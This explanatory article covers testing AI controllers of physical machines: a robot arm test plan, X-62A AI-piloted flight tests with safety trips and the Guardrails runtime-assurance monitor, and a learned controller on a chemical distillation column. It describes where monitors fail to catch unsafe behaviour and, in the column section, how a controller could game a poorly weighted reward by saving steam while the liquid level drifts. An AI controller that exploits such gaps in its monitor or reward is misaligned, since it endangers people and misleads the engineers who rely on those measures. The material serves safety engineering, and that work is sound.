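# Testing AI systems that control physical machines before they enter service

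## What a test plan for an AI-controlled machine contains

An AI system that controls a machine, such as a robot arm, valve, aircraft or road vehicle, reads sensors and computes commands. It sends them to an actuator, a device that turns a command into physical action (a motor, valve, brake or control surface). Before the machine enters service, engineers run it under controlled conditions to check whether it does its task and stays within safe limits. Because these tests can break equipment and hurt people, engineers first agree on a test plan, which specifies what they will do, in what order, within what limits, who will do it, and how they will judge the result.

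In a typical hypothetical case, a laboratory has trained an AI controller in simulation to move a foam block from one tray to another, and the controller is about to drive a real arm for the first time. The team has set acceptance criteria, the measurable conditions that the system must meet to pass. One is that the block must land within 10 mm of its target in at least 48 of 50 trials. The team has also set stop criteria, such as a contact force above 60 newtons, which end the test at once even if the arm is performing its task. Its precautions, the measures that make a test hazard less likely or its consequences smaller, include a speed limit, a fence and a cheap coupling that will snap before the wrist joint does. A test hazard analysis records each hazard that the test creates, with its causes, effects, precautions, corrective actions and remaining risk. One engineer, the safety observer,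 only watches for danger and may stop the arm without asking anyone. A colleague from another group acts as the witness, who confirms that the team ran the test as written and recorded the result correctly, and does not operate the machine.

The arm may act only within its operating envelope, a set range of speeds, loads, positions and surroundings. If it is about to leave that envelope, a separate, simpler monitor overrides the AI controller. This is called runtime assurance. Any stop must leave the arm in a safe state, one it can stay in without causing harm. Cutting the power does not always achieve this, since an arm without brakes can drop its load when the motors lose current. The team has already run a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the real control hardware operated a simulated arm. Engineers expect some difference between how the simulated and real arms behave, which they call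 the sim-to-real gap.

*Robotics*, an overview from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, attributes many robot accidents to testing and other non-routine work, such as programming, maintenance, setup and adjustment. OSHA has no standard specific to robots, but its guidance for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, attributes the finding to studies in Sweden and Japan. The guidance explains that workers first meet the machine during assembly, installation and testing, when design and installation errors also first appear, and that they are often within the arm's reach at the time.

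This evidence is old, since an earlier OSHA directive reported the same finding and called the studies recent. In one Swedish series published in 1984, 14 of 36 injuries happened in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setting up. If robots spend most of their hours in production, the risk per hour must have been much higher in the other work. The accidents that OSHA describes also show that a small mistake can be enough to cause one. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor sent its signal again, the program resumed, and the robot struck the worker. In another case, a robot hit someone during programming, and OSHA lists as one possible cause that the worker did not know what motions to expect. With a learned controller, it can happen that nobody in the room knows what motions to expect.

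### The control loop and the places for a limit

*Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. In the arm, a camera and joint sensors measure positions. Perhaps ten times a second, the AI controller uses these readings to compute a target, such as moving the gripper 20 mm to the left. A low-level controller, which is conventional fixed software, converts the target into motor currents at a much faster rate. The motors move the arm, the sensors read the new position, and the cycle starts again. Because each movement changes the next reading, a small early error can grow over several cycles.

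Engineers can place a limit at several points outside the AI. A filter between the AI and the low-level controller, where runtime assurance is usually placed, can reject any target outside the operating envelope. The low-level controller can cap speed and torque. An emergency stop acts directly on the motors, and a steel end stop blocks the joint whatever the software does. OSHA reserves the term "limiting device" for a device that stops all robot motion and is independent of both the control program and the application programs. Independence matters because a limit that exists only in the AI's training or instructions fails when the AI fails. A filter that relies on the same camera as the AI is only partly independent, since both receive wrong data if the camera shifts.

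A limit also needs room to work. OSHA defines the boundary of a robot's restricted space by how far the robot can still travel after the limiting device has acted. For an arm moving at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking starts and a steady deceleration *a*, that distance is approximately

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

An arm moving at 250 mm per second travels about 56 mm before it stops, assuming a delay of 0.1 seconds before it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it travels 600 mm. Four times the speed requires more than ten times the space, so the speed limit should come first among the precautions for a first run. OSHA's maximum speed for manual mode is 250 mm per second. In this mode, a trained person may stand near a live robot while holding an enabling device, a three-position switch that permits motion only in its middle position. The robot stops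 if the person lets go or clenches the switch in fright.

The stop can take different forms. OSHA describes a monitored stop in which the motors stay powered and hold the arm still, while any further movement triggers an immediate stop. It also warns that a leak in a hydraulic system can release pressure and let an arm fall on a worker. The plan must therefore specify the safe state for each machine and each load.

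### The parts of the plan

The international template for test documents comes from software engineering. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), part 3 of the 29119 series, gives a test plan sections on context, assumptions, stakeholders, communication, risks, strategy, activities, staffing and schedule. A separate test procedure covers start-up, the ordered test cases, and stopping and wrapping up. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) applies the series to AI systems and bases the choice of test methods on their risks. A test plan for a moving machine needs more detail about hazards, which flight testers have long documented. The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022) requires a "test package" that joins the test plan to a safety plan. A plan that draws on both software and flight testing can run in the following order.

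The **objective** is the question that the test will answer. It should be specific enough to show when testing can stop, such as "Find out whether controller version 3 can move foam blocks between the trays at reduced speed without leaving the operating envelope." "Evaluate the new controller" is too vague because it doesn't establish when testing is finished.

**Configuration under test.** The plan identifies the exact model file, its instructions, the low-level software, the safety settings, the gripper, the load and the camera position. OSHA recommends checksums for safety settings. A checksum is a short value computed from the settings, and if it differs, a setting has changed. Checksums also work for model files. After any change, the earlier results are for a different system, so the team has to decide which tests to repeat.

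**Entry conditions.** The plan lists what must be true before anything moves: the controller has passed the simulation stage, the emergency stop has worked that morning, the fence is closed, and the observer is in place. ISO/IEC/IEEE provide for a readiness report on the test environment, and the Air Force Test Center requires the team to review its go/no-go criteria in the briefing before each test. A written list also helps the team resist time pressure, which OSHA includes among the sources of robot hazards.

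**Procedure.** The steps go from the least dangerous to the most. In the example, the controller first computes commands without sending them to the motors. The arm then moves slowly with an empty gripper, and after that with the foam block. Flight testers call this progression a build-up. The Air Force policy requires the team to define clearly how a test approaches a hazardous or unknown condition, and advises smaller steps where predictions are missing or doubtful. It lets teams reorder approved steps only if the new order preserves the build-up and the safety of the test.

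**Acceptance criteria.** "The arm works reliably" is not usable, because two honest people could watch the same run and disagree about it. A usable criterion has a quantity, a limit, the conditions and a number of trials:

> The arm sets the block down within 10 mm of the target centre in at least 48 of 50 consecutive trials. The trials use foam blocks of 0.2 to 0.5 kg, placed at ten marked positions under normal workshop lighting. In all 50 trials, the contact force stays at or below 40 N, the gripper speed stays at or below 250 mm per second, and the whole arm stays within the marked space.

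The first sentence allows some failures of performance, while the second allows no breach of a safety limit. The more trials the team runs, the rarer the faults the test can reveal. The plan also needs a rule for trials that end early, or the team may be tempted to discard the bad ones. It also needs a measuring instrument that the AI does not control.

**Stop criteria.** A force of 45 N fails the trial above, but the arm may finish its movement. At 60 N the test ends. The Air Force Test Center lists events that put a test on hold: unplanned damage, a breach of a safety limit, a hazard that occurs more often than expected or without a known cause, and an unfavourable departure from the simulation. Teams can easily overlook the last of these. An arm that swings along a path it never took in simulation may touch nothing, but the predictions behind the plan were still wrong. A measurable criterion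 for this could be "stop if the gripper is more than 50 mm from its simulated path".

Some tests are meant or likely to damage the machine. For these, the plan should state which parts may break and how much damage ends the test, so that testers can tell whether a cracked gripper, for example, is an expected result or an accident.

**Precautions.** The Air Force policy ranks them. The best is to design the hazard out of the test, which can mean not running it. Next come a change of method, then safety devices, then warnings and active monitoring, with procedures and training last. Each precaution should address a particular cause or effect in the test hazard analysis. Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*, an older and undated guide, explains the logic as a chain from cause to hazard to effect. Precautions break the link between cause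 and hazard, and corrective actions break the link between hazard and effect. One row for the robot arm, turned on its side to fit the page, could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm presses the gripper into the bench. |
| Causes | (a) The AI controller misjudges the height of the block. (b) The camera has moved since calibration. (c) A unit error puts the target below the bench surface. |
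| Effect | Broken gripper, damaged wrist joint, fragments that could injure someone nearby. |
| Precautions | For (a) and (c): a filter outside the AI rejects any target less than 20 mm above the bench. For (b): the operator locks the camera bracket and checks calibration before each session. For the effect: a coupling that snaps at 80 N, a fence, eye protection. |
| Corrective actions | At 60 N the force sensor triggers a stop and the motors hold position. If the arm keeps moving, the safety observer presses the emergency stop. Nobody passes the fence until the test director confirms the safe state. The operator then raises the arm in manual mode. |
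| Risk before precautions | Severity: critical. Probability: occasional. |
| Remaining risk | Severity: marginal. Probability: remote. |
| Remarks | The team sent the filter deliberately wrong targets in the hardware-in-the-loop test, and the filter rejected all of them. |

The committee's scales run from negligible to catastrophic for severity and from improbable to frequent for probability. For a controller that has never moved this arm, the probability rating is a judgement based on little data. This is a good reason to put effort into reducing severity, which depends on mass, speed and the strength of the coupling and is much easier to calculate.

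**Roles.** The operator runs the steps and may stop the machine, but may not change a step. The test director leads the test, decides whether the entry conditions hold and when each step begins, and reports the results. The director may not loosen a criterion during the test or overrule a stop. The safety observer decides only whether to stop the machine. The witness has no authority over the machine, but may record a deviation and refuse to sign.

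The observer must not also operate the machine, because attention to the task delays the stop. Suppose the observer needs 0.7 seconds to notice a danger and press the stop button. An arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 175 mm in that time, before it starts to brake. At 1 metre per second it travels 700 mm, and the observer can't prevent a collision with anything in its path within that distance.

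Permission to start or resume a test should come from outside the test team. Under the US aviation regulator's flight-test rules (FAA, 2021), a person who flies a medium-risk test may not approve its risk plan. The Air Force Test Center requires reviewers with no vested interest in the test's success. After a test is suspended for safety, only the official who accepted the remaining risk, or someone more senior, may let it resume.

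**Records.** ISO/IEC/IEEE separate the actual results, which are what the testers observed, from the test result. They also include an execution log, incident reports, and a completion report with sections for deviations from the plan and remaining risks. *ISO 29119-3*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides on the standard, describes a software team for whom deviations need no special treatment because its tests evolve with the code. For a machine, a deviation can mean that the arm moved under conditions nobody had reviewed. The log should also record the AI's commands before and after the filter. If the filter blocked a dangerous target in 12 of 50 trials, the arm may have met every criterion when the controller alone would not have. The plan should state beforehand whether such an intervention counts as a failure.

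### From recorded data to the full machine

Developers usually work towards the real machine in five stages. In the first, they give the controller sensor readings recorded during earlier runs and compare its commands with what a human operator or an older controller did. The machine does not move during this stage. Because the commands do not affect the next reading, errors that grow from cycle to cycle remain hidden.

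In simulation, the AI's commands move a simulated arm, and the resulting motion feeds back into its next commands. The simulated arm can crash a thousand times without damage, so this is the place to look for rare failures. Simulators are least accurate when the arm touches things, because friction, flexible parts and small signal delays are hard to model.

The hardware-in-the-loop test uses the machine's real electronics, cables and timing. It exposes delays, lost messages and unit or sign errors. Engineers can also send dangerous commands on purpose to see whether the filter and the stop circuit catch them.

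The real machine moves only after that, at first under restrictions such as low speed, a soft load, a small part of its range, and a fence or tether. This stage gives the first measurements of the sim-to-real gap. The team then lifts the restrictions, preferably one at a time so it can tell which change caused a new fault. Passing a test at 250 mm per second is weak evidence that an arm will pass at 1 metre per second, because its dynamics and stopping distance both change. If a fault appears at any stage, or the model is updated, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

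When one company builds the machine and another uses it, the handover usually includes two formal tests. One, the factory acceptance test, takes place at the supplier's premises before delivery. It checks that the machine is complete and meets the contract requirements, and it shows, in simulation or a conventional trial, that the machine works. For robots designed to touch people, OSHA wants the contact forces measured before this test.

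The site acceptance test follows installation and confirms that the equipment performs as expected with the power, services, connected machines and environment at the site. OSHA advises that the integrator, the firm that assembles the complete installation, should perform the test and the user should verify it before the first start-up. The test matters more with an AI controller, because a window or a shiny floor changes what the camera records and so may change what the arm does. A team that repeats only the electrical checks on site, and not the acceptance trials, will miss these effects. After the test, the employer has to keep the installation in the condition that passed and periodically test its stopping performance and safety distances. OSHA also advises a separate risk assessment for each installation in a plant, even where the robots look identical, because one may stand next to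 a wall and another next to a walkway.

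## The X-62A flight tests of AI pilots

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, uses for in-flight experiments. It is also called VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) because engineers can program its flight controls to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 the school and DARPA, the US defence research agency, began flying it with controllers trained by machine learning. In September 2023 such controllers flew it in mock dogfights (close-range air combat) against an F-16 with a human pilot.

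The developers trained these controllers, which they call agents, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. In the aircraft, an agent sends its commands to fixed software, which converts them into movements of the control surfaces. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, explained that agents send commands to the jet as if it were the simulated model.

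### The build-up to a crewed opponent

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In August 2020 it held a virtual competition between AI agents, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, but the team added them before the first flight. An agent trained without such rules might win with a turn that would damage a real wing, so its win rate in simulation is poor evidence that it is fit to fly.

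DARPA had planned to fly the agents on subscale aircraft next, but skipped that phase and went straight to the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) puts the time saved at a year or more. The decision removed a step in which a fault would have endangered only a small aircraft, and it made the programme more dependent on the full-size jet's safety systems.

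The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 of them, shared between ACE and its own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. The ACE agents, from four developers, fought computer-generated opponents at close range, so an agent that misjudged its distance from an opponent could not have collided with it.

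*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies the X-62A, or a Learjet, into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The team planned a similar build-up, in which the lead aircraft can be a computer simulation or a crewed ground simulator before it is a real jet. This lets them test components before risking a mid-air collision.

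Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the December flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish which quantities differed or by how much. The Air Force Test Center's policy is to put a test on hold when results differ unfavourably from the simulation, and outsiders can't tell how close these flights came to being put on hold.

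In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. Lieutenant Colonel Maryann Karlen, then deputy commandant of the USAF Test Pilot School, said in a DARPA video that the tests started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. Defence probably came first because the human pilot, as the attacker, then had more control over the distance between the jets. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour.

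The official accounts do not specify whether 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed or the speed of one aircraft. Two jets flying nose to nose at 600 miles per hour each would close at 1,200. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2, which is at least 1,300 miles per hour for a single aircraft. If 1,200 is the closing speed, two jets on a collision course would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who reacts in 0.7 seconds would leave the aircraft 0.4 seconds to move out of the way. The pilot can add very little protection at that range, so the planned separation has to provide most of it.

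Sources differ on whether the 21 flights reported for the campaign include the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfight phase. Defense One (2024) reports 21 test flights from December 2022 through September 2023, as does DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, which cites the Defense Department's own update. Kohler also gives 21 as a total. The figure therefore most likely covers the whole campaign, including the September dogfights. Some doubt remains because The War Zone mentions the 21 flights first and then introduces the dogfights as a further step. None of these accounts gives a separate number of dogfight flights or specifies how many of the 12 shared flights in December count towards the 21.

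### Why unproven controllers could be low risk

The main protection on the X-62A is a system of "safety trips" more than two decades older than the AI agents. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the system monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues add that experiments on the X-62A have to stay within a small part of the F-16's operating envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover if a test crosses a boundary.

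Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He also called every flight test "low risk", meaning that a test point (one planned manoeuvre or measurement) carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying. These statements can both be true because the rating covers the whole test, including its precautions. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command on one flight in 10, the trips miss one such command in 1,000, and the safety pilot fails to recover from one in 100 of those. One flight in a million would then crash, even with a poor agent. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and a faulty airspeed sensor could give the agent, the trips and the pilot the same wrong reading.

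Gray's argument is stronger for a single aircraft than for a dogfight, because limits on speed or load do not keep another aircraft away. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant at the time, who called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and cited dozens of mid-air collisions between military jets over past decades.

The War Zone lists code for avoiding collisions among the safety trips, but it describes the trips as part of the agents. The Air Current and Hobbs and colleagues place them in the aircraft's own system. It is therefore unclear how much of the automatic protection for the other F-16 and its pilot was independent of the AI.

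Two pilots sat in the X-62A as safety observers and could disengage the AI. Their job was harder than that of an observer beside a robot arm, because an aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching off the power. Someone has to fly it after the AI is disengaged. Gray described the moment after a safety trip as "disconcerting", because the situation still seems to be getting worse before it slowly improves. Safety pilots therefore need practice with safety trips as well as with the aircraft.

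Hobbs and colleagues planned a test in which the safety pilot takes over whenever an outside aircraft comes near, and the team flies only by day and in clear weather. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. That is reassuring, but a human monitor can also fail, as happened in a fatal road test in 2018.

The agents also had to obey the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat. The Defense Department's update, quoted by DefenseScoop, lists requirements on the flight envelope, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A speaker in the DARPA video reported no violations of the training rules. Rules like these make good acceptance criteria because they existed before the agents did, so developers could not adjust them to suit an agent's strengths.

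### Runtime assurance, step by step

The safety trips are a form of runtime assurance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends this method and describes the monitor as deterministic, meaning that the same readings always produce the same response. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on the method, explains that developers want it because techniques for verifying new kinds of controller lag years or decades behind the controllers.

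Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024 and describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second straight towards a geofence, an invisible boundary it must not cross, illustrates how the monitor works.

The monitor first uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude in a simplified model to predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre at that moment. In Guardrails, the backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.

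It then compares this path with the operating envelope. Each limit has a safety function *h*, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For an altitude floor, *h* is the height above the floor. If there are several limits, the smallest *h* counts. The monitor takes the lowest value along the whole backup path, up to a time *T*, and also checks that the aircraft ends in a condition that it can maintain. A second function, *h*ₑ, is positive or zero if it does. The safety margin *m* is the smaller of the two results:

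*m* = min(lowest *h* between now and *T*, *h*ₑ at time *T*)

This calculation allows for recovery time. An aircraft can be inside every limit and already be beyond rescue. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft who is closing too fast to avoid a collision. For the geofence, the room needed depends mainly on the radius of the turn:

*R* = *v*² / (*g* × tan *φ*)

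Here *v* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *φ* is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.35 km. If rolling into the bank takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft covers up to another 300 metres first, so the monitor should act about 2.7 km before the fence. At 300 metres per second, that distance grows to about 5.7 km.

Next, the monitor changes the command. A switching design, such as the safety trips, replaces the controller completely. A filtering design changes its commands only as much as safety requires. Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

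command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = exp(−β × *m*), for any margin *m* of zero or more

At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The designer chooses β, which sets how early the monitor begins to intervene. If λ is 0.5 at a margin of 2 seconds from the fence, it is 0.25 at 4 seconds and about 0.03 at 10 seconds.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched designs, which keep control until the aircraft meets a set condition, from unlatched ones, which can switch frequently. Guardrails returns control gradually as the margin grows. When a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the bouncing but left the pilot less control. The safety trips avoid this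 problem by giving the aircraft to a person.

The Guardrails campaign had 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on load (0.2 to 4 g), altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet) and position (a geofence), separately and in combination. Singletary and colleagues report success at every point, although the measured load overshot its limit by fractions of a g. This happened because they had limited the commanded load, and the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than their model. A test plan should specify before the flight whether the acceptance criterion applies to the commanded or the measured load, since that determines whether a result like this is a pass.

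Singletary has a commercial interest in this result, as chief executive of 3Laws, a company that turns such methods into products. The tests also had a human at the controls, who may not produce the same kinds of bad command as a neural network. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier trial of a related monitor with a neural-network controller and another aircraft to avoid, but the X-62 was simulated.

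### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers specify. Guardrails had no limit on pitch or angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues propose adding both limits in future versions and list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work. Until that is added, a turn that keeps the jet behind a geofence could take it towards another aircraft without the monitor reacting.

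The prediction can also be wrong. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. In a strong tailwind, the aircraft drifts further towards the fence during the turn than the model predicts, so the real margin is smaller than calculated. Wrong sensor data has a similar effect. Engineers can add a buffer, but a larger buffer makes the monitor intervene earlier and leaves less of the envelope for the test. Guardrails already began to act relatively far from the altitude floor.

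Runtime assurance can't show that an agent performs well, because many failures don't break any of the limits the monitor checks. An agent can misread its opponent, waste fuel or never complete its task and still stay within them.

The Department of Defense lists some of these difficulties in its guidebook. It calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge", and warns of added complexity, computing load and verification work. Runtime assurance can reduce the risk of failure but cannot remove it, which conflicts with the department's claim that the method allows teams to explore complex behaviour "without the risk of catastrophic failures". The department also suggests that machine learning may help to detect anomalies, but a learned detector would need its own tests, and a team that relied on one would lose much of the benefit of a simple monitor.

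A team can measure a monitor's errors before giving it authority to act. In a 2015 flight test called Have Raider, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, an automatic collision-avoidance system on the VISTA only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot remained the main protection. Such records show false alarms and late warnings before the monitor's mistakes can affect the aircraft.

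### What to test again after a software change

The X-62A team changed its agents almost daily. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kohler says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. That count is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because a neural network's responses depend on numerical weights set in training, and retraining can alter all of them without changing a line of code.

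An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the safety trips for this pace. The team could update an agent and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". The reasoning holds as long as the change affects only the agent and leaves the monitor alone. A test plan can sort changes accordingly:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The agent's code or weights | All earlier scenarios in simulation, then the real hardware on the ground, then the early steps of the build-up. Earlier performance results no longer count towards acceptance. |
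| The link between the agent and the flight controls | The same, plus units, signs, delays and disengagement in every mode. |
| The monitor, its limits or its backup manoeuvre | Every limit, with deliberate attempts to break it, first in a hardware-in-the-loop test and then in flight with a large buffer. |
| The aircraft, its load or its sensors | The monitor's model and recovery margins first, then the agent. |

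Frequent changes also leave little evidence about any single version. An agent that needed rescuing on one flight in 10, on average, would still have had about an 11% chance of completing all 21 flights without a rescue. Each version flew much less than that, because four developers shared the early flights and kept changing their agents. The clean record is better evidence for the aircraft's safety arrangements than for any of the agents.

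### What outsiders can judge

Officials declined to give a win-loss ratio for the dogfights, citing "national security," according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Hefron told reporters that the purpose was to show that the team could safely test AI agents in air combat. That is a legitimate objective for a test, and the team could meet it regardless of who won.

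Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI (one of the four developers), told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of engagements, but he did not specify whether these were in simulation or in flight. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but the quotation in DefenseScoop does not identify the test.

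The missing safety data is a bigger obstacle to learning from the campaign. Kohler reports that pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights, but not how many automatic safety trips occurred. Because the trips act without the pilots, the agent could have flown well, or the trips could have repeatedly stopped it. Kohler also doesn't give the planned minimum separation, so readers can't tell whether 2,000 feet was the intended distance or closer than planned.

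### Flights in 2025 and 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A's tests still lacked, including real sensors, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. Several later projects have addressed parts of this list.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes Have Remy, in which students at the Test Pilot School flew a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A for more than 100 test points. The company reports that the agent's behaviour transferred well from simulation to flight. Its engineers also reproduced the in-flight behaviour in their simulator, which helped them correct and reload the agent within hours. The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether the flights formed a repeated cycle of training and testing or a single sequence. The difference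 matters because test points flown before a correction are weak evidence about the corrected agent. Have Remy also tested algorithms that check whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation, which could give a team a measurable stop criterion based on the gap between simulation and flight.

In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, the school tested an agent that used live data from a real infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38 training jet. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The article reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put an outside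 developer's agent on the aircraft and tested improved rules for keeping it within limits set by the user. The school next plans to install a new radar and more computing power.

The Air Force has also begun to fly agents on ordinary F-16s modified under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling one of these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Trimble, in *Debrief*, reports that the agents there follow a syllabus much like that of human F-16 students and began with intercepts. A pilot on board can flip one switch to change between human and AI control, and the modification does not change the aircraft's core software. DARPA's announcement mentions no automatic system comparable to the X-62A's safety trips. Gray's argument that the risk was low depended on those trips, so the VENOM team needs to show separately what protects its aircraft when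 an agent gives a dangerous command.

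## A learned controller on a working distillation column

A chemical plant has alarms and automatic shutdown systems that act regardless of who or what is setting its valves. Two Japanese companies relied on such systems in early 2022 when they let a learned controller directly operate a distillation column in a working plant. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control equipment, supplied the controller, and the chemical company JSR supplied the column. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the AI ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February. JSR sold this part of its business to ENEOS in April 2022, and it became ENEOS Materials.

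### Two valves that people still set by hand

A distillation column separates liquids with different boiling points. Heat at the bottom turns some of the mixture into vapour, which rises past liquid running down, and the substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top. The column at the Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene is hard to separate from the other hydrocarbons in the mixture because their boiling points are close together.

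The column gets its heat from a boiler and from waste heat captured elsewhere in the plant. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that waste heat saves steam but its supply varies. Rain or snow can also change the column's temperature suddenly. Operators had to keep the liquid level steady, since swings can spoil the product, while using as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa's announcements do not specify which flow each valve regulates.

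Much of the process already ran automatically, mainly under PID control, the standard method in the process industries. A PID controller compares a measurement, such as the liquid level, with its target and computes a correction from the error *e*:

correction = *A* × *e* + *B* × (sum of *e* over time) + *C* × (rate of change of *e*)

The constants *A*, *B* and *C* set how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, to an error that persists and to one that is growing. Yokogawa considers this method poor at handling several outside disturbances, such as weather and changes in the raw material. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and adjusts the PID targets accordingly. Yokogawa lists rapid vaporisation and large changes in composition among its weak points. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now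 routine* had tried and failed to automate the two valves with APC and with the plant's main control system.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the team avoided processes that PID and APC already handled well. This choice also helped with safety because the operators had been doing the job by hand until the test began and could take it back at any time.

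### What the controller observes, sets and learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It is a form of reinforcement learning, like the method behind the X-62A's agents. "Factorial" means that it chooses a setting for each valve separately. With ten possible settings for each of two valves, it compares 20 settings instead of 100 combinations. "Kernel" means that it evaluates a situation by its similarity to situations met in training. "Dynamic policy programming" limits how far the control policy can change in one update, so a single misleading trial cannot overturn what the controller has learned.

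The controller's output is a manipulated variable, the setting of a valve. Yokogawa also sells AI that only chooses targets for PID controllers or suggests targets to operators. Direct control gives the AI more authority than either, because a bad command reaches the valve without passing through a PID loop or a person.

Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, said that the AI has to refer to "a large number of sensors and control valves". Yokogawa's announcements do not list the sensors on this column. They also describe the controller's goals without giving the reward formula. The AI had to hold the level, keep the products within specification and make the most of waste heat. In Yokogawa (2023), Matsubara called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and recommended building knowledge of process control into it. A simple reward for this column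 might be:

reward = −(level error)² − *p* × steam used − *q* × impurity above the limit

The designer chooses the weights *p* and *q*. If *p* is too large, the AI can earn a high reward by saving steam while the level drifts, so a high reward should not be an acceptance criterion. The test team should measure level, purity and steam separately, against limits that the plant set independently of the reward.

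### How control passed from operators to the AI

The companies transferred authority in steps between August 2020 and January 2022. The right-hand column of the table lists the kinds of fault each step could have missed.

| Step | Who set the real valves | What the staff did | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a plant simulator | Operators, as before | Engineers built the simulator and trained the AI on it. | Differences between the simulator and the column |
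| Review against past and live data | Operators, as before | Engineers and veteran operators judged the AI's proposed settings. | How the column responds to the AI's settings |
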